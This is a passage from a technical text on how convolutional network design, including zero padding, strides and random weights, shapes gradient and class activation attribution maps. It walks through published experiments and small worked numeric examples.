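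The last two tests changed only the light's position, so they go further than inspecting feature maps. They show that the score depends on where the light appears in the frame, and that the affected positions coincide with the lines in the blank image's feature maps.

A line that runs through many feature maps will also appear in a class activation map unless positive and negative weights cancel it. The viewer would see it as a bright strip over sky or road, with nothing in the photograph to account for it.

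Similar patterns occur in other networks. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* (Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined DeepLab-V3, which labels every pixel of a street scene. For an all-zero image, most feature maps in one of its late layers were constant, but several contained multiple lines. Adding a single small object to the blank image produced nine evenly spaced spots of activation in the layer's average map. The spacing matched the gaps in the layer's dilated kernel, so most of the spots lay over empty background.

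*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) reports a more recent case in a network that models the activity of biological neurons. Some units in a late layer responded strongly to every stimulus. These units were at the edges of the feature maps, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers sampled only from the centre. The researchers still kept the edge units in their analysis, because the artefacts are part of how the network normally operates and leaving them out would misrepresent it. Similarly, cropping the border off an explanation map makes it tidier but may hide something that affects the score.

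### Uneven padding

Padding can also have a lopsided effect. As the earlier example of a six-pixel row showed, a layer with a stride of 2 may use the zeros on the left and never reach those on the right. To use the padding evenly, the input width $h_{l-1}$ and output width $h_l$ of a downsampling layer must satisfy

$$
h_{l-1}=s\,(h_l-1)+k-2p .
$$

In ResNet-18, the downsampling layers have a stride of 2 and either 3 × 3 kernels with one zero on each side or a 7 × 7 kernel with three. In both cases $k-2p=1$, so the condition becomes $h_{l-1}=2h_l-1$, and the input to each of these layers must have an odd width. There are five such layers. Working backwards through them, Alsallakh and colleagues show that the image must have a width of

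$$
h_0=32a+1
$$

for some whole number $a$, and likewise for the height. The usual image size of 224 fails this test, while 225 passes:

| Image width | Widths after each downsampling layer | Padding used |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 112, 56, 28, 14, 7 | All except the last row (bottom) and last column (right) of zeros, in all five layers |
| 225 | 113, 57, 29, 15, 8 | All of it, in all five layers |

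VGG-16, whose pools have no padding, needs a multiple of 32, so 224 is fine.

In a ResNet trained on 224-pixel images, the kernels of the downsampling layers overlap the zero padding more often at their top and left than at their bottom and right. Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues measured this in ResNet-50 by averaging each layer's 3 × 3 input patches over channels, positions and training images. They also averaged the learned kernels. Most of the average patches were symmetric, with clear exceptions at the downsampling layers and the layers just before them. The average kernels of the downsampling layers were asymmetric in a similar way. These asymmetries disappeared in a network trained on 225-pixel images, which links them to the padding. The comparison is needed because kernels can be asymmetric for other reasons. In a handwriting recognition network, for example, the many vertical strokes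 in the data might cause the asymmetry.

Uneven padding therefore produces a different border signal on each side of a trained ResNet's feature maps. It also leaves a lasting asymmetry in the weights, which process every part of the image.

### Filters that respond to the border

The line patterns appear in averages over a whole layer. Garcia Gasulla and colleagues instead looked for individual filters that respond to padding, and called these filters padding aware neurons. They examined ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet.

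They ran a batch of photographs through the network and sorted each filter's activations into five groups: the top row, the bottom row, the left column, the right column and everything else (the centre). They then compared each border group with the centre using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 if their ranges do not overlap.

An ordinary edge detector can also have a high value, because zero padding creates a sharp edge along the side of the feature map. Most of the centre contains no such edge, so the border and centre values differ even if the filter does not respond specifically to padding. The researchers therefore made a second comparison using only the most extreme values from the centre, as many as there were in one border. If the filter's response to the padding still stood out, they counted it as padding aware. One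 filter in ResNet-50 had a value of 0.53 for the top row in the first comparison and 0 in the second, which identified it as an ordinary edge detector.

A threshold of 0.5 in both comparisons yields 81 padding aware neurons in ResNet-50 (2.0% of the filters examined), 138 in MobileNetV3 (2.7%) and 58 in GoogLeNet (1.7%). Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the ResNet-50 count to 193. Of the 81 ResNet-50 filters found at 0.5, 60 respond to only one side of the map, most often the bottom.

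The method finds only filters that touch the padding directly. Garcia Gasulla and colleagues also describe a filter in ResNet-50 that responds along the second row from the top. Its 3 × 3 kernel cannot reach the padding from there, so the information must come from an earlier layer. When they replaced the zeros with mirrored values from the feature map (reflect padding), the response disappeared. Border information therefore spreads inward in a real network, as it did in the eight-pixel example, which suggests that more filters carry it than the percentages indicate.

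To see whether these filters affect the output, the researchers switched the 81 in ResNet-50 to reflect padding and left the rest of the network unchanged. As a control, they did the same to 81 other filters chosen at random from the same layers. They ran both versions on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and added up the probabilities each class received.

Changing the padding-aware neurons shifted the totals for most classes. The total for "drum" fell to 0.91 times its original value, and the total for "cheetah" rose to 1.10 times. The totals fell by more than about 7% for 25 classes and rose by more than 7% for 12. Almost all of the 25 were objects, such as backpacks, tents and candles, and 11 of the 12 were animals. The random control had much smaller effects. Garcia Gasulla and colleagues conclude that the network uses padding as evidence for some classes and against others. They suggest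 that photographs of animals may be better framed, with the important features farther from the border, but they did not test this.

For most photographs, however, these filters adjust the scores without changing the predicted class. The original and altered networks disagreed on the class of only 67 of the 5,000 images whose scores changed the most. For the 30 images with the largest changes, both networks predicted the same wrong class.

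The control does not rule out every alternative explanation. The researchers picked the 81 filters because their outputs at the border were unusual, so replacing the zeros there was bound to change those outputs more than those of random filters. The network also had not adapted to the new values, so part of the shift could come from unfamiliar activations rather than the loss of useful information about the border.

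### Reading position out of a trained network

If padding marks the border and the mark spreads inwards, activations in the middle of a feature map could encode the distance to each side. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested this in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* by trying to recover positions from networks trained only to classify images.

They took VGG-16 and ResNet-152 with their ImageNet weights and froze them. They then trained a small read-out module, a single 3 × 3 convolution without padding, to turn the frozen feature maps into a fixed target picture. One target was a smooth ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right. The target was the same for every photograph, so the module could not succeed by recognising objects. It needed features that varied with position. Islam and colleagues measured success by the rank correlation between the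 module's output and the target, where 1 means that the pixels are in exactly the right order. For the horizontal ramp, they obtained:

| Input | Module alone | With VGG-16 | With ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Black image | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| White image | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Random noise | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The module failed when it worked directly on the image, so the information comes from the frozen networks. This information is also easier to recover from deeper layers. The correlation for photographs was 0.10 with only the first of VGG-16's five groups of layers and 0.66 with only the last. Some of that increase may reflect the larger number of feature maps in the deeper groups, but the correlation still rose from 0.61 to 0.66 between the fourth and fifth groups, which have 512 maps each.

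Islam and colleagues traced the information to padding by removing all the zero padding from VGG-16, which reduced the correlation for photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. But they kept the old weights, which the network had learned with padding in place, so the fall might partly come from feeding the layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

The all-black and all-white images provide cleaner evidence. Without padding, a convolution turns a constant image into a constant feature map, and no read-out could extract a ramp from that. The correlations of 0.75 and above for these images must therefore come from the padding at the border.

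*Position, Padding and Predictions* avoids the problem of mismatched weights by training a separate five-layer VGG for each type of padding. The correlation for photographs was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding (which wraps the image around to its opposite side), 0.22 with replicate padding (which repeats the outermost values), 0.21 with reflect padding, and 0.20 with no padding. According to the study, circular padding ranks second because values from the opposite side usually do not match those at the edge, so the border still shows up as a jump. The 0.20 without padding must have some other source, perhaps regularities in the photographs.

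Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found a second way for a network to pick up location, which does not need a bias. They placed the same image patch in the top left or bottom right of a larger image and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had a single convolutional layer with one 5 × 5 kernel, zero padding, a ReLU and a max pool over the whole map. It classified every image correctly, even though the patch was identical in both cases and the pool discards all positions.

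In one dimension, the kernel (0, 0, 1) copies every pixel one place to the left. If the only bright pixel is at the right end of the row, its copy lands inside the map and the maximum is 1. If it is at the left end, its copy would land outside the map, so the maximum is 0. The maximum therefore depends on the pixel's position, because the layer doesn't compute responses beyond the edge.

Kayhan and van Gemert tested how far from the border this kind of information is available. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, placed each in the top left or bottom right of a black 112 × 112 square, and surrounded the square with black margins of up to 512 pixels. BagNet-33, whose receptive fields are only 33 pixels wide, could distinguish the two positions only close to the border. ResNet-18 could still distinguish them with a margin of 128 pixels. No pixel in an ordinary 224 × 224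 image is more than 112 pixels from the border, so in a network like ResNet-18 the border can in principle influence the result everywhere in the image.

They also compared three sets of weights. Random weights worked only fairly close to the border, weights learned on ImageNet worked farther away, and weights trained for the task worked farthest away. The ImageNet result matters most for explanation maps because it concerns features the network learned for ordinary classification.

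Global average pooling does not remove position information either. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small photographs in one square of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the square. They gave the last convolutional layer one feature map per square, so pooling produced one average for each possible answer. The network reached 100% accuracy on grids of up to 7 × 7 squares. In a second network, they randomly shuffled the averages before the final linear layer, so their order no longer matched that of the feature maps. Accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid fell to 21.4%. When the task was to recognise the object instead of its position, shuffling reduced accuracy much less, from 82.1% to 69.9%.

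Averaging a feature map discards where in the map the activation was, but a filter that responds only to objects on the left has a high average only when something is on the left. The network then encodes position in which maps are active. The weight $w^c_k$ for such a map makes the class score depend on the object's location, even though every cell in the map has the same weight.

In this experiment, networks with reflect and replicate padding also reached 100%, so location information does not have to come from zeros in the padding. The black background may have helped, because black pixels around a photograph act much like zero padding. In a related test, *Position, Padding and Predictions* trained networks without padding to classify small photographs placed on a 13 × 13 grid. The networks reached 78.8% accuracy on a black background but only 24.9% on a white one.

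Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that uneven padding may partly explain why networks can encode position, because the image sizes in the early studies produce it. This is plausible for ResNets. Kayhan and van Gemert used only even image sizes, so the first layer of their ResNet-18 used less padding at the bottom and right than at the top and left, and their task was to distinguish the top left from the bottom right. But uneven padding cannot be the whole explanation, because position information is also available from the single-layer network, which has no downsampling, and from VGG-16, which pads evenly at the 224 × 224 size that Islam and colleagues used. Uneven padding might account for some of the gap between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, but these networks also differ in depth and design. Running the read-out test on a ResNet at 225 × 225, where the padding is even, would help to separate these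 causes.

Later research on image generators has reached similar conclusions about padding. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) studies networks that produce images by gradually removing noise. A pixel in a noisy image is almost never exactly zero, so a row of exact zeros in a cell's receptive field marks the border. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) uses this effect by inserting artificial borders inside the feature maps to supply position information in the middle of large images.

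### Adversarial perturbations near the border

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. Gavrikov and Keuper noticed in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that these changes often follow unusual patterns at the edges of the image. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with four types of padding, attacked 1,000 test images in several ways, and averaged the size of the change at each pixel over the successful attacks.

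The perturbation patterns depended on the attack. When attacks were limited in how much they could change any single pixel, their perturbations were spread fairly evenly over the image, except in the outermost pixels and those just inside, where kernels overlap the padding. Compared with the rest of the image, changes there were larger with APGD-CE, which follows the gradient, and much smaller with Square, which searches at random without using gradients. When the limit was on the total change to the image, the perturbations were concentrated mostly on the centre.

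These attacks therefore behave differently at the border, but they do not always concentrate there. The anomalies had similar shapes for most types of padding, so zero padding is not their only possible cause. They largely disappeared in networks that Gavrikov and Keuper had trained to resist attacks. Because a successful attack changes pixels all over the image, a large average change at the border does not prove that the attack depended on those pixels.

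The study also compared explanation maps before and after an attack, using LayerCAM, a variant of the class activation map. In ordinarily trained networks with zero padding, the highlights moved towards the centre, even though the attack (APGD-CE) had made its largest changes at the border. With the other padding types and a strong attack, the highlights moved to the border. A class activation map therefore does not necessarily become brighter where an attack changes the image most. CIFAR-10 contains mostly centred objects, and Gavrikov and Keuper caution that less tidy images or other architectures might give different results.

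### Judging a bright edge in a single map

A highlight at the edge of an image can be an accurate account of how the network arrived at its score. The eight-pixel network makes it possible to check this exactly. Suppose its score is the average of the fourth layer, so that its class activation map is simply that layer's row of activations. Now give the fifth pixel a value of 1 and leave the others black:

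| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7/8 |
| Fifth pixel bright | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11/8 |

The left edge is the second brightest place in the new map. It supplies 3/8 of a point to the score, so a map that hid it would be less faithful. But the edge cell also has the value 3 for the black image, so it contributes nothing to the rise from 7/8 to 11/8. The bright edge would mislead someone who wanted to know what in the picture had raised the score, and so would the brightest cell, which is two places to the left of the bright pixel.

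Finding a border signal in a large network's feature maps does not show how much it affects the prediction for a particular photograph. If the signal adds the same amount to every class score, it does not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. It could still appear in the attribution map for each class.

Later layers can also compensate for the signal. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compared types of padding in networks that increase image resolution. Training reduced the error near the edges to roughly the same level for every type, even zeros, which are a poor guess at what lies beyond the border. An activation that looks abnormal in an early layer may therefore have little effect on the output.

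Successful read-out tests have a similar limit. They prove that the features contain position information, but researchers added the read-out module and trained it to find that information, and the classifier's own final layer may give the same features little weight. Even the experiment on padding aware neurons, which did change the network, mainly describes averages over thousands of images. For one photograph of a springer with a bright strip along the top of its map, inspecting the feature maps can establish that padding produces activation there. Finding out whether the prediction depends on that activation requires changing the image or the padding and measuring the score again.

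## Untrained networks: what gradient maps show before any learning

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a pattern recurs in its attribution maps with each new set of random weights, the pattern must come from the architecture, the image or the attribution method. If the pattern remains when random noise replaces the photograph, it doesn't come from the photograph's content. These comparisons show what can appear on a map without learning, but not what happened in a particular trained network, because training may have strengthened or overridden the pattern.

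### The parameter-randomisation test

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test for attribution methods. They computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again. A method whose maps barely change cannot reveal much about what the network learned. Their largest test used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps from the output back to the first layer. They also randomised single blocks while leaving the others alone, and repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

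The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In earlier theoretical work that Adebayo and colleagues cite, Nie and colleagues concluded that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which may explain why the maps stayed the same.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as having passed. But when measured by a structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

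In input times gradient and integrated gradients maps of a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and when pixels were ranked by signed value, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Many heatmaps hide this change because they show only absolute values.

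In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its gradient maps again differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. But the input-times-gradient maps still showed the digits clearly, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for real explanations.

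### Centre bias without training

*When Random Saliency Looks Trained* (2026) proposes that maps from random and trained networks can also look alike because both are biased towards the middle of the image. It attributes this bias to factors such as zero padding and the growth of receptive fields with depth, based on ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time. The bias persists when the inputs are random, so photographers' habit of centring their subjects cannot be the only cause.

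The bias is largely absent from two kinds of network that do not rely on convolution. A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes information between all of them in each layer. In both designs, a corner pixel has as many routes to the output as a central one. The weaker bias therefore fits the path-count argument, which predicts weaker gradients for pixels with fewer routes.

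Zero padding produces more centre bias than a padding method that gives every pixel the same number of routes, but less than using no padding, as the path counts of Alsallakh and colleagues imply.

A bright centre in the attribution map of an ordinary photograph could mean that the network has detected the object or that the architecture concentrates attribution there. The study separates these possibilities with a corner-shift benchmark, which moves the object away from the centre, and a Center-Shift Index, which measures how the attribution moves in response. Training shifts part of the attribution towards the object, while the architecture still dominates the maps of random networks. The abstract gives only the direction of these results, without effect sizes or a formula for the index, so we can't tell from it how much of the central brightness in a trained network's map comes from the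 architecture.

These findings are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues, who saw gradient maps change a lot when the weights became random, because two maps can differ at almost every pixel and still both tend to be brighter towards the centre. In the path-count example, with a 5 × 5 image and three layers, a corner has 169 paths and the centre has 625. If the gradients are normally distributed, vary independently from pixel to pixel, and have average squares proportional to the path counts, the squared gradient is on average 3.7 times as large at the centre as at a corner. Yet the absolute values from two separate draws of the weights have a correlation of only about 0.06. Nearly everything would seem to have changed in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, but averaging the absolute values over many draws would give a map with a clearly brighter middle.

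The plain gradient can therefore pass the randomisation test and still have a centre bias. Centre bias explains only part of what Adebayo and colleagues found, because it could make two maps similar in broad layout but could not preserve the outline of a junco.

### Edges and texture

Adebayo and colleagues explain the surviving outlines with a very small network that has one 3 × 3 convolution, a ReLU and a sum over all the cells. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the kernel weights that connect it to cells where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area, the same cells are on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge in the image, some cells switch off and the gradient changes, even if the network is untrained.

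The border of the image has a similar effect, as a one-dimensional version shows. Take a row of ten pixels, five with the value 8 and five with the value 2, and a kernel with the arbitrary weights −2, 1 and 2. With one zero of padding at each end, the result is:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
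| Cell after the ReLU | on | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| Gradient | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The gradient is 1 in the uniform areas and changes around the real edge, between pixels 5 and 6, and at both ends of the row. The last two pixels have gradients of 3 and 2, the same as the two pixels just before the real edge. In this network, a plain strip of sky along the side of a photograph would get the same gradients as the outline of an object.

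Maps built from activations can also pick out objects without training. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up all the feature maps at the end of a ResNet-50 and treated the cells with above-average totals as the object. They compared the resulting box with the true one and counted it as correct if the overlap was at least half of the total area that the two boxes covered. The percentages of correct boxes were:

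| Map | Network | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Bird photographs, trained | Bird photographs, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of feature maps | ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Sum of feature maps | Vision transformer | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| Class activation map | ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |

With the plain sum, the random ResNet scored within about four percentage points of the trained one. The class activation map did much worse with random weights because it also depends on the final layer's weights for each class.

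These scores partly reflect how people take photographs. Cao and Wu note that many of the pictures contain one large object, so even a box around the whole image gets a non-trivial score. A map that was just bright in the middle might also score well. But their heatmaps for pictures with several objects highlight the separate objects, which centre bias alone would not produce.

Cao and Wu suspect that the cause is texture. Backgrounds tend to be smoother than objects, and they propose that a ReLU is more likely to output zero in smooth regions, increasingly so in deeper networks. To test this, they replaced the ReLUs in the random network with other functions. The score on the bird photographs fell from 41.8% to 22.6% with the sigmoid and to 18.1% with the arctangent. The choice of function clearly matters, but exact zeros do not seem essential, since softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU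 that never reaches zero, scored 51.6%, higher than the ReLU.

If texture is the cause, it could also explain some highlights in the background. Leaves and rough grass have plenty of texture, so they could raise an untrained network's activations much as a bird does. This might be why the trees and grass in the tench photograph are highlighted, even if the network never linked them with fishing. Texture is a weaker explanation for highlights in clear sky, which has little of it.

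### When the method multiplies by the image

Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image's structure appears in the map. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied fixed images by random vectors instead of gradients and found that the image's structure dominated the result. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, whose black backgrounds remain zero after multiplication, so the digit stays visible.

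*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports similar behaviour in VGG-19. Input times gradient still showed the bird in a photograph no matter which layer the researchers randomised. CGI, their modification of that method, stopped showing the bird's structure when they randomised any one layer.

Preprocessing determines which colour in a photograph corresponds to zero. ImageNet networks usually subtract an average colour from the input, so zero corresponds to a shade of grey. The pixel values of a white cloud or a black shadow are then far from zero, and multiplying them by the gradient gives a product larger in magnitude than that of a grey area with the same gradient. A bright patch of sky may therefore stand out on the map only because it is bright.

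### Starting weights that leave a mark after training

A network's random starting weights still affect its gradient maps after training. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks had the same design and training data but different starting weights. Their accuracies were similar (87.4% to 89.1%), but their gradient maps for the same photograph often differed greatly.

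To measure this, Woerl and colleagues averaged the 30 maps for each image to get a mean map $\mu$, and calculated the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall sizes of the two:

$$
\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}.
$$

The average ratio was 0.59 on Imagenette, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. Across the three image collections, the averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. In examples that Woerl and colleagues picked to show the variation, some individual maps highlighted quite different areas from the mean map. For a picture of a golf ball, there was almost no overlap.

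Training also adds to this noise, along with the starting weights, because it presents the images in random order. In a separate comparison, networks with the same starting weights had a ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for networks with different ones. Slower training with another algorithm gave a ratio of 0.79, so the noise is unlikely to come from one particular training recipe. Deeper networks tended to be noisier and wider ones less noisy. Maps from other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, also varied between networks. Grad-CAM varied less at the last layer, but the variation could still change which broad region looks important.

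Whether this variation counts as an error depends on the purpose of the map. A highlight that appears in only one of 30 equally accurate networks is noise to someone who wants to know which parts of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. But it may correctly describe that network's sensitivity, which matters to someone who needs to understand that particular network because it has been deployed. Woerl and colleagues are mainly concerned with the first purpose.

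Woerl and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging the maps from many separately trained networks. If the noise is independent across networks, it falls with the square root of their number, so averaging 30 maps with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 would raise the ratio to about 3.2. Averaging cannot remove effects that all the networks share, and Woerl and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of the architecture remains. Averaging signed maps makes random positive and negative gradients cancel, which also removes any centre bias in the noise. Averaging absolute values would keep that bias and make it easier to see.

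### Checkerboards in measured maps

The path-count argument traced checkerboards to strided kernels whose width is not a multiple of the stride. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give an example that breaks this rule. A 2 × 2 kernel with a stride of 2 gives even path counts. But if the kernel is

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},
$$

the gradient of the summed output repeats these four numbers across the whole image. One pixel in four has a gradient of −1 and the others have 1. Even path counts therefore prevent a checkerboard only if the weights are equal as well. A random 2 × 2 kernel will almost always produce one, although its pattern changes with each draw.

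Herdt and colleagues wanted clean maps from the middle layers of a network, partly to see which cell nuclei a tumour detector relies on. They tried three ways to remove the checkerboard:

- The first changes only the backward pass. At each strided convolution after the first, it shifts the gradient by up to one cell in each direction and averages the four versions. Cells that leave the map on one side re-enter on the opposite side, so the method mixes gradients from opposite borders.
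- The second applies the same shifts to the forward pass, which also changes the network's predictions. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to 73.00%, and ResNet-34's fell from 73.29% to 53.25%.
- The third replaces each strided convolution with a smooth reduction in size between two newly trained convolutions. This cost at most 0.17 percentage points of accuracy.

Smoother maps sometimes had worse deletion scores. This score measures how quickly the network's confidence drops as pixels are removed, starting with those that have the highest attribution. A lower score is better. With DeepLIFT, which compares an image with a neutral reference, the score was 11.8% higher for the third remedy and 16.2% higher for the first, averaged over the ImageNet networks and layers. Herdt and colleagues suggest that some pixels do matter more in the original network because of its strides.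 If so, the checkerboard partly reflects how the network works, even though it gives no information about the sky or the dog.

### Why some methods give the border high scores

Zero padding tends to lower the plain gradient near the border of an image, because pixels there have fewer paths to the output. Some attribution methods still produce bright borders because they also use activations, which Alsallakh and colleagues found that padding can raise at the border.

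Rectified Gradient, the 2019 method by Kim and colleagues, is a clear example. It works backwards from the class score like an ordinary gradient calculation, but at each ReLU it lets the gradient through only where the product of activation and gradient is large enough. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $R_i^{(l+1)}$ is the gradient that reaches it from the layers above, the rule is

$$
R_i^{(l)}=
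\begin{cases}
R_i^{(l+1)} & \text{if } a_i\,R_i^{(l+1)}>\tau,\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The threshold $\tau$ is a percentile of the products in that layer. For their main visual comparisons, Kim and colleagues set it at the 98th percentile, so only the top 2% of units pass on any gradient.

Suppose the first five cells of a longer row have these values:

| Cell | 1 (border) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
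|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 12 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 6 | 2.4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The border cell has the smallest gradient and the largest product. With a threshold of 5, it is the only one of the five cells that passes its gradient back, so all the attribution in this part of the image will come through the border. In a 224 × 224 feature map, the outermost ring contains 1.8% of the cells. If padding raised the products all along the border, that ring could account for nearly all of the 2% that the threshold allows.

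Kim and colleagues fix this by setting the gradient to zero along the border, in a ring that is always one cell wide in their code. That ring covers every cell that a 3 × 3 kernel computes partly from padding, but with a 5 × 5 kernel there are two rings of such cells. Border signals that earlier layers have carried inwards can also remain in the activations.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the fix could make attributions faint for features next to the border. They write that this was not a significant problem in their experiments, but give no measurement of it. The path counts give an idea of the possible cost. For the row of five pixels and three layers of ones, removing the end cells before each backward step changes the counts as follows:

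| Gradient at the border | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 13 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Set to zero | 5 | 12 | 17 | 12 | 5 |

An end pixel drops from 52% of the middle pixel's count to 29%, and in a square image a corner drops from 27% of the centre's count to 9%. The fix removes false highlights at the border but strengthens the centre bias. People probably wouldn't notice the loss in photographs with the object in the middle, so a photograph with a springer spaniel in the corner would be a harder test.

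The same issue affects the experiment in which Kim and colleagues covered the upper left corner of every training image with noise and added up the attribution each method gave to this useless patch. Rectified Gradient and DeepLIFT gave it little, while the plain gradient, integrated gradients and the other methods gave it more. But the architecture tends to weaken gradients in the corners anyway, and the border fix, if it was active, would weaken them further. A noise patch in the middle of the image would better test whether a method gives little attribution to a useless region.

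## Networks with regions cut off: attribution where no influence is possible

Kim and colleagues covered a corner of every training image with noise. The corner held no information about the class, but changing the noise could still change the score, so a non-zero gradient there could be correct. To show that an attribution map is definitely wrong, researchers need a region that cannot affect the score. They can make one by setting to zero every weight that connects the region to the output. Any positive attribution in that region is then wrong, regardless of the image or what the network has learned.

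Cutting a region's connections removes only that region's influence and leaves the image unchanged. Blacking out its pixels would not be enough, because a network can still respond to the shape and position of the blacked-out patch (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*).

### One weight for a whole feature map

Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single feature map with two cells, which hold 2 and 3. The head multiplies the first cell by 1 and the second by 0, so the score is 2 and the second cell is disconnected. These multipliers are also the gradients. Grad-CAM averages them to get a weight of 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, which gives (1, 1.5), so the second cell receives the higher attribution even though it has no influence on the score.

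Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose a method that skips the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$
H^c_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.
$$

For the two cells this gives (2, 0), which is how the score actually came about. Before the final ReLU, Grad-CAM differs from HiResCAM at each cell by

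$$
\sum_k\left(\alpha^c_k-\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)A^k_{ij}.
$$

The gradient in a disconnected cell is zero, so Grad-CAM's whole value there, $\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k_{ij}$, is error. The error is large when the cell has high activations in feature maps that raise the score elsewhere in the image.

A better choice of weight does not solve the problem, because any positive weight applied to both cells leaves their values in the ratio 2 to 3. XGrad-CAM, a successor to Grad-CAM, gives more weight to gradients at cells with high activations. In the example, the first cell has 40% of the total activation, so the weight is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 (leaving out a constant that normalising removes). The resulting map, (0.8, 1.2), has a total of 2, which matches the score, but the disconnected cell still receives most of it.

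Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence. With activations of 4 and 1 and gradients of 1 and −1, the score is 3, but the mean gradient is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. Draelos and Carin show a milder case in a trained network. In one photograph, Grad-CAM highlights only the plant for the class "potted plant", while HiResCAM also highlights other parts that contributed to the score. An unhighlighted background in a Grad-CAM map therefore does not prove that the network ignored the background.

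### Random weights and a disconnected half

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM makes this error in a simple untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters and no padding, followed by a ReLU, a max pool and a single linear layer that produces the score. The linear weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. The lower half of the image therefore has no influence, apart from a thin strip where kernels reach across the boundary. All the other weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

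$$
\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2 .
$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image under the kernel, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The feature maps have $h\times w$ cells before pooling and $h'\times w'$ after. The bound has the same form in both halves of the image, and it is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, even where the score cannot depend on the patch.

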